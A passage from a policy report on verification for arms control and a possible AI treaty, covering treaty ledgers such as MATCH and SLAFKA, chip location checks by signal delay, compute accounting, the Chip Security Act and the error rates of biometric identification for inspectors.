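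The Stimson Center also changed the type of ledger it tested between the two versions. MATCH 1.0 used Hyperledger Besu, a blockchain set up with permissioned access. MATCH 2.0 used Forestrie, a DataTrails product that has no smart contracts or blockchain consensus process. It stores entries in a hash tree, and participants can check that nobody, including DataTrails, has altered them. It is more like the public log that records website certificates than the ten-state ledger in which seven members must approve each entry. Vestergaard and colleagues prefer Forestrie because it is faster and uses less energy. Their choice suggests that tamper-evident records were worthwhile for this job but voting on each entry was not.

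Critics of MATCH objected that it would only tidy up the accounts, since its designers did not build it to catch smugglers. Vestergaard and colleagues reply that honest mistakes create so many discrepancies that nobody can tell which ones deserve attention.

Their reply has some force. If 750 of 1,000 transfers showed discrepancies and three of these concealed a diversion, investigators with time to examine 75 at random would have a one-in-ten chance of examining any given diversion. If better records reduced the honest mistakes from 747 to 72, they could examine every remaining discrepancy. This works only if the export and import reports for a diverted shipment disagree. Someone who controls both companies can enter matching figures, or enter nothing. MATCH also will not help when a company does not know that its flame retardant contains a controlled chemical, because the company will not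 record the shipment.

National authorities also worried about cybersecurity, costs and "verification creep", the possibility that the OPCW or their own governments might see individual deals when the convention requires only yearly totals. Some would need to change their laws before they could use an outside company's software. In May 2025 the Stimson Center was still estimating the cost of a possible exercise with three or four national authorities, and had not said that the exercise would go ahead. Ten months later, Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) still described both MATCH and SLAFKA as prototypes in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

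### Proposals for weapons transfers and biological reporting

Ledgers for conventional weapons exist only as proposals. In 2021 Persi Paoli and Vestergaard found that nobody had developed or piloted one for small arms. Yousif and Marshall's 2023 report for the Stimson Center, *Distributed Ledger Technology for Arms Control and Management*, proposed three versions. One would connect a country's arms manufacturers with its licensing officials, another would track transfers between two countries, and the third would cover several countries.

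A ledger might help with forged documents. If an importing government signed an end-user certificate, which names the final recipient of a weapon, customs officers along the route could check that nobody had altered it. But a corrupt official could sign a false certificate. The weapons would also need markings that are hard to remove or copy. Persi Paoli and Vestergaard warn that poorly applied serial numbers could undermine the whole system even if the ledger worked perfectly.

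Smith and colleagues propose a similar check on export documents for biological equipment and materials. Laboratories could also record hashes and times for transfers of dangerous samples while keeping the scientific data private. An inspector could then tell that a laboratory had written its records at the time and not fabricated them later. But as of March 2026, nobody had used ledgers or AI tools for reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention or under UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Only a few states had announced that their export-control authorities had begun adopting either technology.

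Missing reports are a bigger weakness in biological reporting than altered ones. The convention has no standing system of verification and relies on voluntary annual reports. Of its 189 members, only 60 reported every year from 2020, and 35 had never reported by mid-2025. Smith and colleagues cite analyses that attribute the gaps more to a lack of staff and administrative capacity than to political resistance. A system that protects submitted reports does little for a ministry that lacks the staff to prepare them. AI tools that extract information from old reports and draft new ones seem more likely to help, if officials check the results.

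### Getting enough parties to join

Commercial ledgers have gone further, with mixed results. The shipping company Maersk and the technology company IBM ran TradeLens, a platform for shipping firms to share trade documents. In November 2022 they announced they would close it because too few companies had joined to make it commercially viable. Smith and colleagues attribute the failure at least partly to a lack of buy-in, incentives and institutional support.

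A treaty ledger would not have to make a profit, but low membership could hurt it more than it would hurt a commercial ledger. MATCH can reconcile a shipment at its source only if both the exporter and the importer use it. Vestergaard and colleagues suggest starting with the 15 European Union countries that already use the OPCW's own declaration software. Those are more than half of the Union's 27 members, but both countries would use MATCH in only 30% of the possible trading pairs. In every other pair, at least one government would still report in the old way. The share of trade covered would be higher than 30% if the largest traders joined.

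Governments adopt even conventional software slowly. The OPCW introduced new declaration software in 2020, and 39 national authorities used it for their 2023 declarations. Another 20 used an older OPCW program or their own software. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, although some have little trade to declare. Consultation on nuclear ledgers has involved even fewer states. *Evaluating Member State Acceptance of Blockchain for Nuclear Safeguards* (Frazar, Vestergaard et al., 2019) reports on a workshop with 15 participants from nine IAEA member states.

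Ledgers have done better where one organisation could get the others to join. Walmart Canada introduced one for 70 freight carriers in 2021. Yousif and Marshall report that disputes affected nearly 70% of invoices before then and less than 1% by 2022. The OPCW's problem looks similar, but its members have less incentive to solve it. A carrier with a disputed invoice waits for its money, so it has a strong reason to correct the record. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not explicitly require members to resolve discrepancies, and a government that ignores one loses little.

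In 2018 South Korea's customs service began a pilot with 50 companies, including ten in Singapore and Vietnam, to clear low-value online exports. The companies got faster clearance in return for sharing data. By 2022 the service was making the system fully operational and connecting it to its existing customs platform. A treaty body could try something similar, perhaps by promising fewer routine inspections to states whose records matched.

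The Advanced AI Society's "proof of control" standard (2026) concerns companies' AI agents, not treaties between states. A ledger of AI chips under the draft superintelligence treaty would be more like MATCH, in which one state reports an export and another reports its arrival. Officials could match chips one by one using the serial numbers the draft requires, which would be easier than matching nuclear material, because nuclear plants split and combine batches. The ledger would still need both the exporting and the importing state to take part, and smuggled chips would not appear in it.

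### How far each use has progressed

In the table, a concept exists only on paper, and a prototype is working software with invented or simulated records. A pilot handles real transactions for a limited group. Routine use means an organisation relies on the system for its ordinary business.

| Use | Furthest stage | Participants and data | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear transit matching (PNNL) | Prototype | Laboratory team, simulated reports | Team recommended a multi-user version in 2019 |
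| SLUMBAT | Prototype | Safeguards professionals, fuel-supply scenario | Led to SLAFKA |
| SLAFKA | Prototype | Finnish regulator as partner, fictional operators | Still a prototype in March 2026 |
| MATCH | Prototype | 12 national authorities and the OPCW, invented trade | Still a prototype in March 2026 |
| Conventional arms transfers | Concept | None | Three hypothetical designs in 2023 |
| Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540 reports | Concept | None | Not in use in March 2026 |
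| South Korean export clearance | Pilot | 50 companies, real exports | Becoming fully operational in 2022 |
| Walmart Canada freight invoices | Routine use | 70 carriers, real invoices | Disputes below 1% in 2022 |
| TradeLens | Routine use | Shipping companies, real trade documents | Closure announced in November 2022 |

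## How facts about weapons and chips reach the ledger

The trial ledgers for nuclear and chemical trade stored whatever their users typed in. If an exporter enters 40 drums of a chemical and ships 30, every copy of the ledger will show 40. Programmers call this the oracle problem, because an oracle is the source that supplies a ledger with facts from outside. The oracle may be an inspector, a sensor or even a market where people bet on the answer, and any of them can be wrong.

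Cryptography protects facts only after they reach the ledger. Burford suggests hashing photographs and videos so that states can trust them despite deepfakes. Hashing would expose later edits, but it would not detect a picture that was faked before it was hashed. Using several sources helps if their errors are independent. If three electricity meters each give a wrong reading 5% of the time, independently of one another, at least two will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if the host runs a second cable around all three, they will all give the same wrong reading.

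### Correct declarations and complete ones

Suppose State A declares 500 warheads at eight depots. Inspectors open a sample of the containers and find a warhead in each. This is good evidence that the declaration is correct, meaning that the declared items are as described, but it is no evidence that the declaration is complete, because State A may have more warheads at an undeclared ninth depot.

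A ledger can't show that a state has declared everything. If State A lists eight depots, the ledger looks the same whether a ninth doesn't exist or State A is hiding it. Someone still has to find a hidden depot, but the ledger can make State A commit beforehand to a statement that it has no others, and the discovery would then prove that State A lied.

The IAEA first built its nuclear inspection system around declared facilities, and Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, and under newer agreements the agency can visit suspect sites much more easily, often after a tip from a national intelligence service. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest version of the system, which is encouraging,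 although this finding can't account for undiscovered violations.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the same division to AI. Verifiers have to check that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules. They also have to check that known data centres have no undeclared uses and that nobody has a hidden data centre.

With chips, inspectors could get closer to a complete record by counting at the factory. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, which is one reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. If factories have made a million chips and inspectors can account for 985,000, then 15,000 are missing. A ledger makes that subtraction easy, but the evidence comes from the people watching the factory. At the peak speed that the draft superintelligence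 treaty assigns to an Nvidia H100, 15,000 of them would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under a day. A factory count also misses chips made in secret factories and chips sold before the counting began. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists both local manufacture and older chips as ways to evade checks on imports.

### What inspectors can see

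In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, where they could also spy. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. If a country had 20 suspicious tremors a year and one was a test (invented figures), three random visits would have a 15% chance of reaching the right site, and seven would have a 35% chance. The two sides never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

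Inspectors at an AI data centre could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras, but they would find it much harder to tell what the chips had been used for. Uranium enriched for a bomb differs measurably from reactor fuel, whereas computations leave no physical traces, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) observe in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*. They add that nuclear inspectors can estimate how long a state would need to produce enough material for one weapon and schedule visits at shorter intervals, but nobody can make a comparable estimate for AI.

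Advance notice weakens inspections too, since a host who knows the date can move the evidence. Interviews and whistleblowers may reveal what inspectors miss. Baker and colleagues consider both methods relatively simple and well established, but the value of these methods depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

### Tags, seals and location alerts

Nuclear treaties have mostly limited missiles and bombers, which are large enough to count. Perry and Zhukov note that this left the warheads of shorter-range weapons outside formal verification. A warhead is small and is kept in a container much of the time, so inspectors need some way to recognise it again.

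A tag gives an item an identity, and a seal shows whether anyone has opened it. If a treaty allows 500 missiles and inspectors tag each one, any untagged missile is a violation, and an inspector who sees one doesn't have to count the other 500. Tagging therefore helps somewhat with completeness, but only where inspectors or cameras can look.

A cheat can copy a tag, move it to another item, or leave it in place and swap the item. A swap is the hardest to rule out with warheads, because the tag is usually on the container. Inspectors could confirm the contents by measuring their radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal the warhead's design. Engineers are therefore developing information barriers, devices that take the measurement and show only whether the expected nuclear material is present. The host and the inspectors must both trust the device, and each has a reason to tamper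 with it. Research at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California has concentrated on protecting the sensors themselves, according to the lab's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects*.

Burford would connect the tags to a network. Inspectors would visit a facility and attach location devices to the treaty-limited items, and the parties would agree on a boundary. A smart contract would then alert every party if any device sent a signal from outside that boundary.

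As described, the program reacts only to a signal from the wrong place. A state that wants to move a missile could remove the device and leave it in the shed, or wrap it in metal to block its signal. The program should therefore also raise an alert when the signal stops. A seal between the device and the missile would help detect removal, but inspectors would have to return to check it.

### Where a chip is

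A location check is useful only if a registry, such as the one the draft treaty would require, lists where each chip should be. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends that a single body track each chip's intended location through every resale.

The most promising way to check a chip's location remotely is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its private key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond the round trip takes. If a chip that is supposed to be in Singapore answers a server there in two milliseconds, it is no more than 200 kilometres from the server. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds by fibre, or 25 by radio.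 Slow equipment can make a chip appear farther away than it is, but it cannot appear nearer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank IAPS, therefore describes the method as harder to fool than satellite positioning, though much less precise.

CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A timing error of a third of a millisecond can cause that much uncertainty. The method therefore could not reliably distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one in Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait.

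A smuggler in Shanghai cannot pass the timing check by relaying the server's question from Singapore, because the reply would arrive too late. But if the smuggler extracts the chip's private key and puts it in a small computer in Singapore, that computer can answer on time. MIRI, which also produced the *Mechanisms* report, warns in its *Summary* (2026) that current chip security is not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key.

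Much of the disagreement about location checks depends on who the attacker is. IAPS found them feasible and relatively cheap, using software alone. CSET also considers them feasible, but at a "non-trivial cost" and with significant shortcomings that it says have had too little attention. It expects them to generate leads for physical inspections and make smuggling more expensive. Both reports are about American export controls, where the opponent is usually a smuggling company. Under a treaty, the opponent could be a government with its own chip laboratories. CSET also proposes that an organisation certified by the US Commerce Department run the servers, which China is unlikely to accept in an agreement between equals.

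Even an accurate location does not show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company's regional customers or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. Someone on another continent can also rent a chip without moving it.

### What a chip has been doing

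Inspectors could answer some of these questions through attestation, especially if future chips could sign a log of their work as well as their identity and software. Baker and colleagues think chips could eventually give the clearest view of how people use them. They also describe "severe security challenges", including that a state may not trust the company that built the chip. A Chinese inspector reading a statement signed by an American chip has to consider whether the chip's designer left a way to forge it.

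Other methods use separate equipment that both sides have examined. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips so that verifiers could compare it with the declared work. Alternatively, verifiers could rerun a few randomly chosen parts of a declared training run on computers that both sides trust, then use power meters to estimate whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity used.

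This last approach is a form of compute accounting, in which an operator tries to show that its data centre had too few spare chip-hours to break the rules. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At peak speed, about 28,000 of them are enough to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model, so inspectors would have to account for 99.6% of the hours. If real training ran at 40% of peak speed, they would still have to account for about 99%. A power meter that was off by 1% would leave enough room for a violation, and a cheat could also spread the work over several months.

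### Proofs about a model

A zero-knowledge proof might let a state show that a secret model obeys a rule without handing over the model. Li, Zhu and Lyu, in *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament*, propose such proofs, together with hidden digital watermarks, for an international AI inspectorate. They would sort systems into legal classes by a risk score:

R = α·log₁₀(C) + β·D + γ·A

Here C is the amount of computation, D is the sensitivity of the data and A is a measure of autonomy, while α, β and γ set how much each counts. A state could commit to its three values and prove that R is below the limit. The proof would show that the arithmetic was right, but C would still have to come from a reliable record of what the chips did, and somebody would have to decide how autonomous the system was.

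The state could also prove that one model is harmless and use another. Running both the test and the deployed system inside a protected area of a chip, which attests to the model it has loaded, might prevent this if the chip is secure. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in 2025 that zero-knowledge proofs for AI still required so much computation that only fairly narrow uses were practical.

### How ready the methods are

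Baker and colleagues described a plausible workaround for every technical problem they found, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have never been tested against a determined attacker. They expect states to be able to evade the chip-based and external monitoring methods until research makes substantial progress. For the narrower task of checking exported chips, Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes options that governments could introduce in about a year. Physical inspections need the least preparation but require the most access.

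| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Number and condition of chips at a known site | Almost immediate, given access (MIRI) |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possible violations of any kind, including hidden sites | Relatively little preparation, uncertain effectiveness (Baker and colleagues) |
| Location by signal delay | Rough location of a chip | Feasible for export control (CSET), not secure against a well-resourced attacker (MIRI) |
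| Attestation of a chip's work | What software and models a chip ran | Unsolved problems, and insecure chips may need replacing (Baker and colleagues) |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Devices still to be designed or identified (Baker and colleagues) |
| Power meters and rerunning work | Whether declared work explains the chips' use | Unsolved problems, needs trusted computers (Baker and colleagues) |
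| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a committed model or record meets a rule | Narrow uses only, because of cost (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse) |

### Chip checks in law and on the market

Location checks have advanced furthest because the United States wants to stop chips from being smuggled to China. Reuters discovered that in 2025 US authorities were hiding tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have also demonstrated the signal-delay method on Nvidia's H100.

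In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It also said it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to use it, but gave no starting date. Voltgrid News adds that Nvidia had not explained what would happen to a company that refused, and that the attestation behind the tool works only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips.

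The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for exported chips. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported the same day that the House's bill included the act and that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days.

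A House committee approved an earlier version of the Chip Security Act in March. That version, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Periodic audits at the customer's site qualify as a mechanism, so the department could satisfy the law without any signal-delay checks. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced. According to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the text also cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence that disables a chip, so the required mechanism could report a smuggled chip without disabling it.

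The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

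These checks apply to chips that leave the United States. A treaty would have to apply them to American data centres as well, and let other states see the results.

### From an alert to a finding

Automatic checks produce so many reports that even very rare errors add up. Suppose a treaty puts location tags on 10,000 items and each tag reports every hour. The tags would send 87.6 million reports a year. If one report in a million wrongly placed an item outside its boundary, the system would produce about 88 false alarms a year, or one every four days. Hourly checks on 100,000 chips, with the same error rate, would produce about 876 false alarms a year.

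If one state actually moves a missile during the year and the system catches it, 88 of the year's 89 alerts will still be false, so any single alert has about a 1% chance of being real. This happens even though the tags are 99.9999% accurate, because honest behaviour is so much more common than cheating. If the software imposed a penalty for each alert, honest states would receive 88 of the 89 penalties.

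The software could raise an alert only after two reports in a row that a tag was out of place. This would delay alerts by an hour and, if errors were independent, reduce false alarms to about one in 11,000 years. But waiting would only filter out brief glitches, and real faults often persist. A damaged tag may report the wrong place every hour until someone repairs it, and interference with satellite signals could affect every tag at a base at once. A state could even cause false alarms at a depot on purpose, so that inspectors stop taking its alerts seriously before the state moves anything.

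An alert can safely be automatic if it only prompts people to investigate. The software could notify the parties, preserve the raw data and begin the host's reply period. Eighty-eight inquiries a year among ten states is about nine each, which a small office could handle, and a photograph or a replacement tag would resolve many of them.

People must decide whether an alert shows a violation. The missile may have left for repairs that the host forgot to declare, or an inspector may have entered the boundary wrongly. Someone must also judge whether the host's explanation is credible and whether the breach is serious. Baker and colleagues recommend particular caution with verification tools that can also enforce an agreement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

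Even an alert can make a crisis worse. If 300 missile tags stopped transmitting during one, every rival government would know within seconds and might mistake a power failure for preparation for war. The parties would need an agreed way to call the host immediately, and inspectors close enough to check in person.

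## Biometric identification of inspectors, operators and restricted persons

An inspector who comes to check an alert has to show at the gate that she is the person the treaty agency appointed. A biometric check tests her body itself, not just whether she carries the right passport or signing card. It could also identify the operators of a weapon or data centre, and people an agreement bars from travelling or doing certain work.

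### From a capture to a decision

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes how software compares faces. Patrick Grother works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, which tests the products of most leading developers. A face check begins with a capture, usually a photograph. Software finds the face and straightens it, and a neural network calculates the template. The software then scores how similar this template is to the one from enrolment, and the system's owner chooses the threshold for a match.

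Each developer of face recognition software scores the similarity of two photographs on its own scale, and the score is not a probability. In an example from Grother, one recent algorithm gave two photographs of John Lennon, taken roughly five years apart, a score of 6,803.72, and another gave them 0.4118. Both scores were strong matches. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the photographs. A treaty would therefore need to set a tolerated error rate rather than a minimum score, specify how to measure it, and require a new test whenever the software changed.

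A stricter matching threshold reduces false matches but can sharply increase false non-matches. In a May 2026 test of one iris product, NIST searched a database of 500,000 people using a single eye. When the threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of searches, the product missed 1.2% of the people who were in the database. When it allowed them in 0.1%, the product missed 11.3%. With both eyes, the same change raised the miss rate only from 0.51% to 0.61%, so a treaty agency that wanted a strict threshold should scan both.

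When an inspector gives her name, the software only has to compare her face with the template stored under that name. If a visitor gives no name, the software has to search everyone on the list. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* explains that a search is harder because, for a stranger, the software must produce a low score against every person in the database.

### Current error rates

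By default, NIST's one-to-one face tests allow one false match per million comparisons. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that, at that setting, an algorithm ranked 112th of more than 350 on border photographs in March 2026 wrongly rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs. For fingerprints, Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale in latest NIST* reports a much lower miss rate. The tests use different people and conditions, so their results are not a fair ranking of the biometric methods.

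| Test | Task | False matches allowed | Genuine people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, 112th-ranked algorithm | Confirm a claimed identity | 1 in a million comparisons | 1.08% |
| Iris, both eyes, one product | Search 500,000 people | 1 in 1,000 searches | 0.61% |
| Iris, one eye, same product | Search 500,000 people | 1 in 1,000 searches | 11.3% |
| Fingerprint, Idemia's product | Search 1.6 million images | 1 in 1,000 searches | 0.03% |

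The best iris product outperforms the one in the table. Neurotechnology's *IREX 10 Evaluation*, the developer's summary of its own NIST results, reports that the company's software ranked the right person first in 99.83% of two-eye searches. This figure involves no threshold, so it applies when a human reviews the top candidate.

If 500 inspectors each take a face check four times a week, a 1.08% rejection rate would mean about 22 rejections a week. Many of those inspectors would get in on a second attempt. In iris tests, NIST finds that misses tend to happen when people blink, move or look away. But an eye injury would cause repeated failures, so the site needs a guard who can check people by hand. An impostor might then fail the camera check on purpose and try to persuade the guard. Grother reports that software is far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the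 people doing the comparing are tired, untrained or in a hurry.

Average error rates also hide large differences between groups. For one search algorithm, NIST found about 200 times as many false alarms for East Asian women as for European women. The database held about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, but the extra chances for error would explain only a small part of the gap. Grother shows that in one-to-one comparisons of men aged 20 to 35, with the same threshold for everyone, another algorithm's false match rate ranged from about 1 in 24,000 for Eastern Europeans to about 1 in 1,550 for the worst-affected region. An agency with inspectors from many countries would need to test the software on each group and set the threshold for the worst case.

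These rates come from comparing people who made no effort to look alike. A government sending an impostor could choose someone of the right age, sex and ancestry, or even a twin. Face software often cannot tell identical twins apart, who make up about 0.7% of the US population. Iris patterns distinguish them better, though NIST's iris report cites evidence that some newer methods score twins' eyes as more alike than the traditional method did.

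### Searching 500 people, 10 million or everyone

The expected number of false matches is the number of comparisons multiplied by the false match rate. The table uses rates of one per million and two per billion. NIST's iris test implies roughly the stricter rate, since one false alarm per 1,000 searches, each against 500,000 people, is one per 500 million comparisons.

| Task | Comparisons | False matches at 1 per million | False matches at 2 per billion |
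|---|---|---|---|
| Search a roster of 500 inspectors | 500 | 0.0005 | 0.000001 |
| Search a watch list of 10 million | 10 million | 10 | 0.02 |
| Check that none of 8 billion people enrolled twice | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ |

This arithmetic is approximate. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that some search algorithms do not simply run a series of separate comparisons, so their errors have to be measured at the intended scale.

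Even the looser rate is good enough for the inspectors. A random stranger would match someone on the roster about once in 2,000 attempts. If 20 strangers tried each year, one would succeed about once a century. Asking visitors for their names would reduce each stranger's chance to one in a million.

With a watch list of 10 million, the looser rate is useless, because every innocent traveller would match ten people on average. An airport with 100,000 passengers a day would have to resolve a million false matches daily. The stricter rate would still produce about 2,000 a day. Recognising a listed person is easier than avoiding false matches for everyone else. In February 2023, an Idemia algorithm correctly matched 99.88% of faces in NIST's 12-million mugshot test, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. Grother placed his 2004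 portrait among those of 12 million other people, and ten algorithms found it from later pictures, including one in full profile.

To check that nobody in the world has enrolled twice, the software would have to compare every person with every other. For n people that is n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ for 8 billion. At one false match per million comparisons, each person would falsely match about 8,000 others. At two per billion, each would still match about 16. For only one person in a thousand to have a false match, the rate would have to be about one in eight trillion. Combining both irises with several fingerprints might achieve this, but multiplying their separate error rates to estimate the combined rate assumes that the errors are independent. NIST notes that a person's left and right irises are slightly correlated, and that the correlation is stronger with some newer software.

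A treaty would rarely require enrolling everyone. If an agency licensed 100,000 operators and wanted to check that none held two licences, it would have to compare about five billion pairs of biometric records. The looser false-match rate would produce 5,000 false matches, but the stricter one would produce about ten, which a small office could investigate.

### Inspectors, operators and buyers

No published proposal for an AI treaty appears to call for biometric identification. Biometrics could help with some tasks the draft superintelligence treaty would create, such as admitting inspectors and keeping track of former researchers, but this use is an extrapolation from its text. In nuclear arms control, Burford proposes a treaty ledger that accepts data only from inspectors and devices authenticated with cryptographic keys. He also mentions Oaro, a company that sells ledger-based identity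 checks for nuclear manufacturing and airports.

Admitting inspectors is the easiest use of biometric identification, because the list is short and inspectors want to be recognised. Deciding who owns the camera is harder. The host wants to keep out anyone not on the list, while the agency wants to know that its own inspector made each report. If the host checks inspectors at the door and the agency checks them separately before they sign, neither needs to trust the other's device. But the host would then have a good biometric template of every inspector, which its intelligence service could use to recognise them if they later travelled under other names.

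Burford describes nuclear missile launch systems in which two officers must turn keys at the same time, with the keys too far apart for one person to reach both. The distance ensures that two people are present but does not show who they are. Biometric readers could confirm that both are authorised, and many commercial data centres already use such readers at their doors. An AI treaty might go further and require one operator from the host and another from the agency before anyone restarts an idle cluster. The check would not stop two operators who had agreed to cheat.

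Identifying buyers of AI compute is closer to becoming law, though without biometrics. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, using details such as names, addresses and means of payment. A face check would make it harder to open an account with someone else's passport, but the largest buyers are companies. If a front company orders 10,000 chips, its director may pass every check, and investigators would still need to find out who controls the company.

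### Travel bans and Resolution 2396

International law already requires states to collect biometric data to identify terrorists. The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2396 in December 2017 in response to the return of foreign terrorist fighters from Iraq and Syria. According to a brief from the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), the UN body that follows up on states' duties under the resolution, states "shall develop and implement systems to collect biometric data". The data could include fingerprints, photographs and facial recognition, and states must comply with domestic law and international human rights law.

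The resolution requires states to collect the data but only encourages them to share it with each other and with bodies such as INTERPOL, the international police organisation. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Urges Strengthening of Measures to Counter Threats Posed by Returning* (2017), Egypt's representative wanted to require states to give INTERPOL their information on suspected terrorists, and had also tried to tie the new technology to money for poorer countries.

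In the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security caused by terrorist acts* (2017), the American delegate said that "all countries, not just a few" would now develop the capability. Four years later, 118 of the UN's 193 members had made at least marginal progress (CTED, 2021), but 75 had not, despite the Security Council's binding decision. A biometric travel ban under an AI treaty would depend on the same border agencies, and a banned person could travel through a country that does not check.

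Resolution 2396 covers terrorists, so it does not require states to collect the biometrics of weapons designers or AI researchers. The Security Council imposes travel bans under its sanctions on particular countries, and some states use biometrics to enforce their own bans. In 2013 NIST described how the United Arab Emirates checked visitors' irises against a watch list of several hundred thousand people it had expelled. Officials could scan those people's irises because they had been in the country.

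A treaty agency might want to stop people it has never met. It could build a watchlist from photographs on social media and company websites, but it could seldom get irises or fingerprints that way. Suppose it listed 5,000 people and an airport checked 100,000 passengers a day against the list. The airport would have about 500 false matches a day at a rate of one per million comparisons, or one a day at two per billion. Officers would have to investigate each match before detaining anyone, and human review does not always catch errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 after face recognition errors.

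### Systems that join biometrics to a ledger

Two captures of the same face are never identical, so a ledger cannot recognise a face by comparing hashes. Existing systems match faces outside the ledger and use it to record the result or to store a credential that the person receives after a successful match.

The UN Joint Staff Pension Fund pays more than 80,000 people in about 190 countries and needs to know each year that they are still alive. For decades it posted them a form to sign and return. In 2021 it introduced an app called the Digital Certificate of Entitlement. Pensioners enrol once, then photograph their face each year, and the app compares the picture with the enrolled template. The system records the proof of life on a permissioned ledger so that auditors can see when it was given. Pensioners can still use the paper form. The app saves them from depending on the post, mostly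 because of the phone and the face check. The ledger adds less for them because they already have to trust the fund to decide whom to pay.

This is a one-to-one check of people who want to be recognised, as an inspector would. If the software rejects a living pensioner, she can try again or send the form, but a rejected inspector may lose hours in which the host can hide evidence.

The World Food Programme began testing Building Blocks in Pakistan in January 2017, with about 100 people. That May it moved to the Azraq refugee camp in Jordan, where 10,000 Syrian refugees used it to buy food. A refugee looks into an iris scanner at the supermarket till. Software checks the scan against the UN refugee agency's registration database, and the Building Blocks ledger then deducts the purchase from the refugee's allowance. The programme extended the system to more than 100,000 refugees in Jordan and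 later to Bangladesh. It reached about a million people in the two countries, though not all of them used iris scans.

The World Food Programme reported that Building Blocks cut its bank transfer fees in Jordan by about 98% by settling with shops in bulk instead of paying through accounts for each family. A conventional database could have kept the same accounts. In the early trials the programme ran every computer on the network, so the ledger did not protect refugees or other agencies from a mistaken or dishonest operator. The ledger became more useful as a shared record when other aid organisations joined and could check whether a family was already receiving help.

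National privacy regulators have little power over either system, because UN bodies are immune from national courts and authorities. A treaty agency would probably want the same immunity so that a host country could not seize its records. Its inspectors and anyone on its watch list would then need an independent body within the agency to hear their complaints.

World ID is a much larger, privately run system. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, launched it publicly in 2023 under the name Worldcoin. It offers "proof of personhood", evidence that an account belongs to a human who has not already registered. A metal sphere called an Orb photographs a person's irises, and software compares the resulting template with those of everyone already enrolled. If it finds no match, the person's phone creates a secret number, and a public ledger stores a commitment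 to it. The phone can later give a website a zero-knowledge proof that its commitment is on the ledger, without revealing which one. A separate code for each website prevents the same World ID from registering twice on that site.

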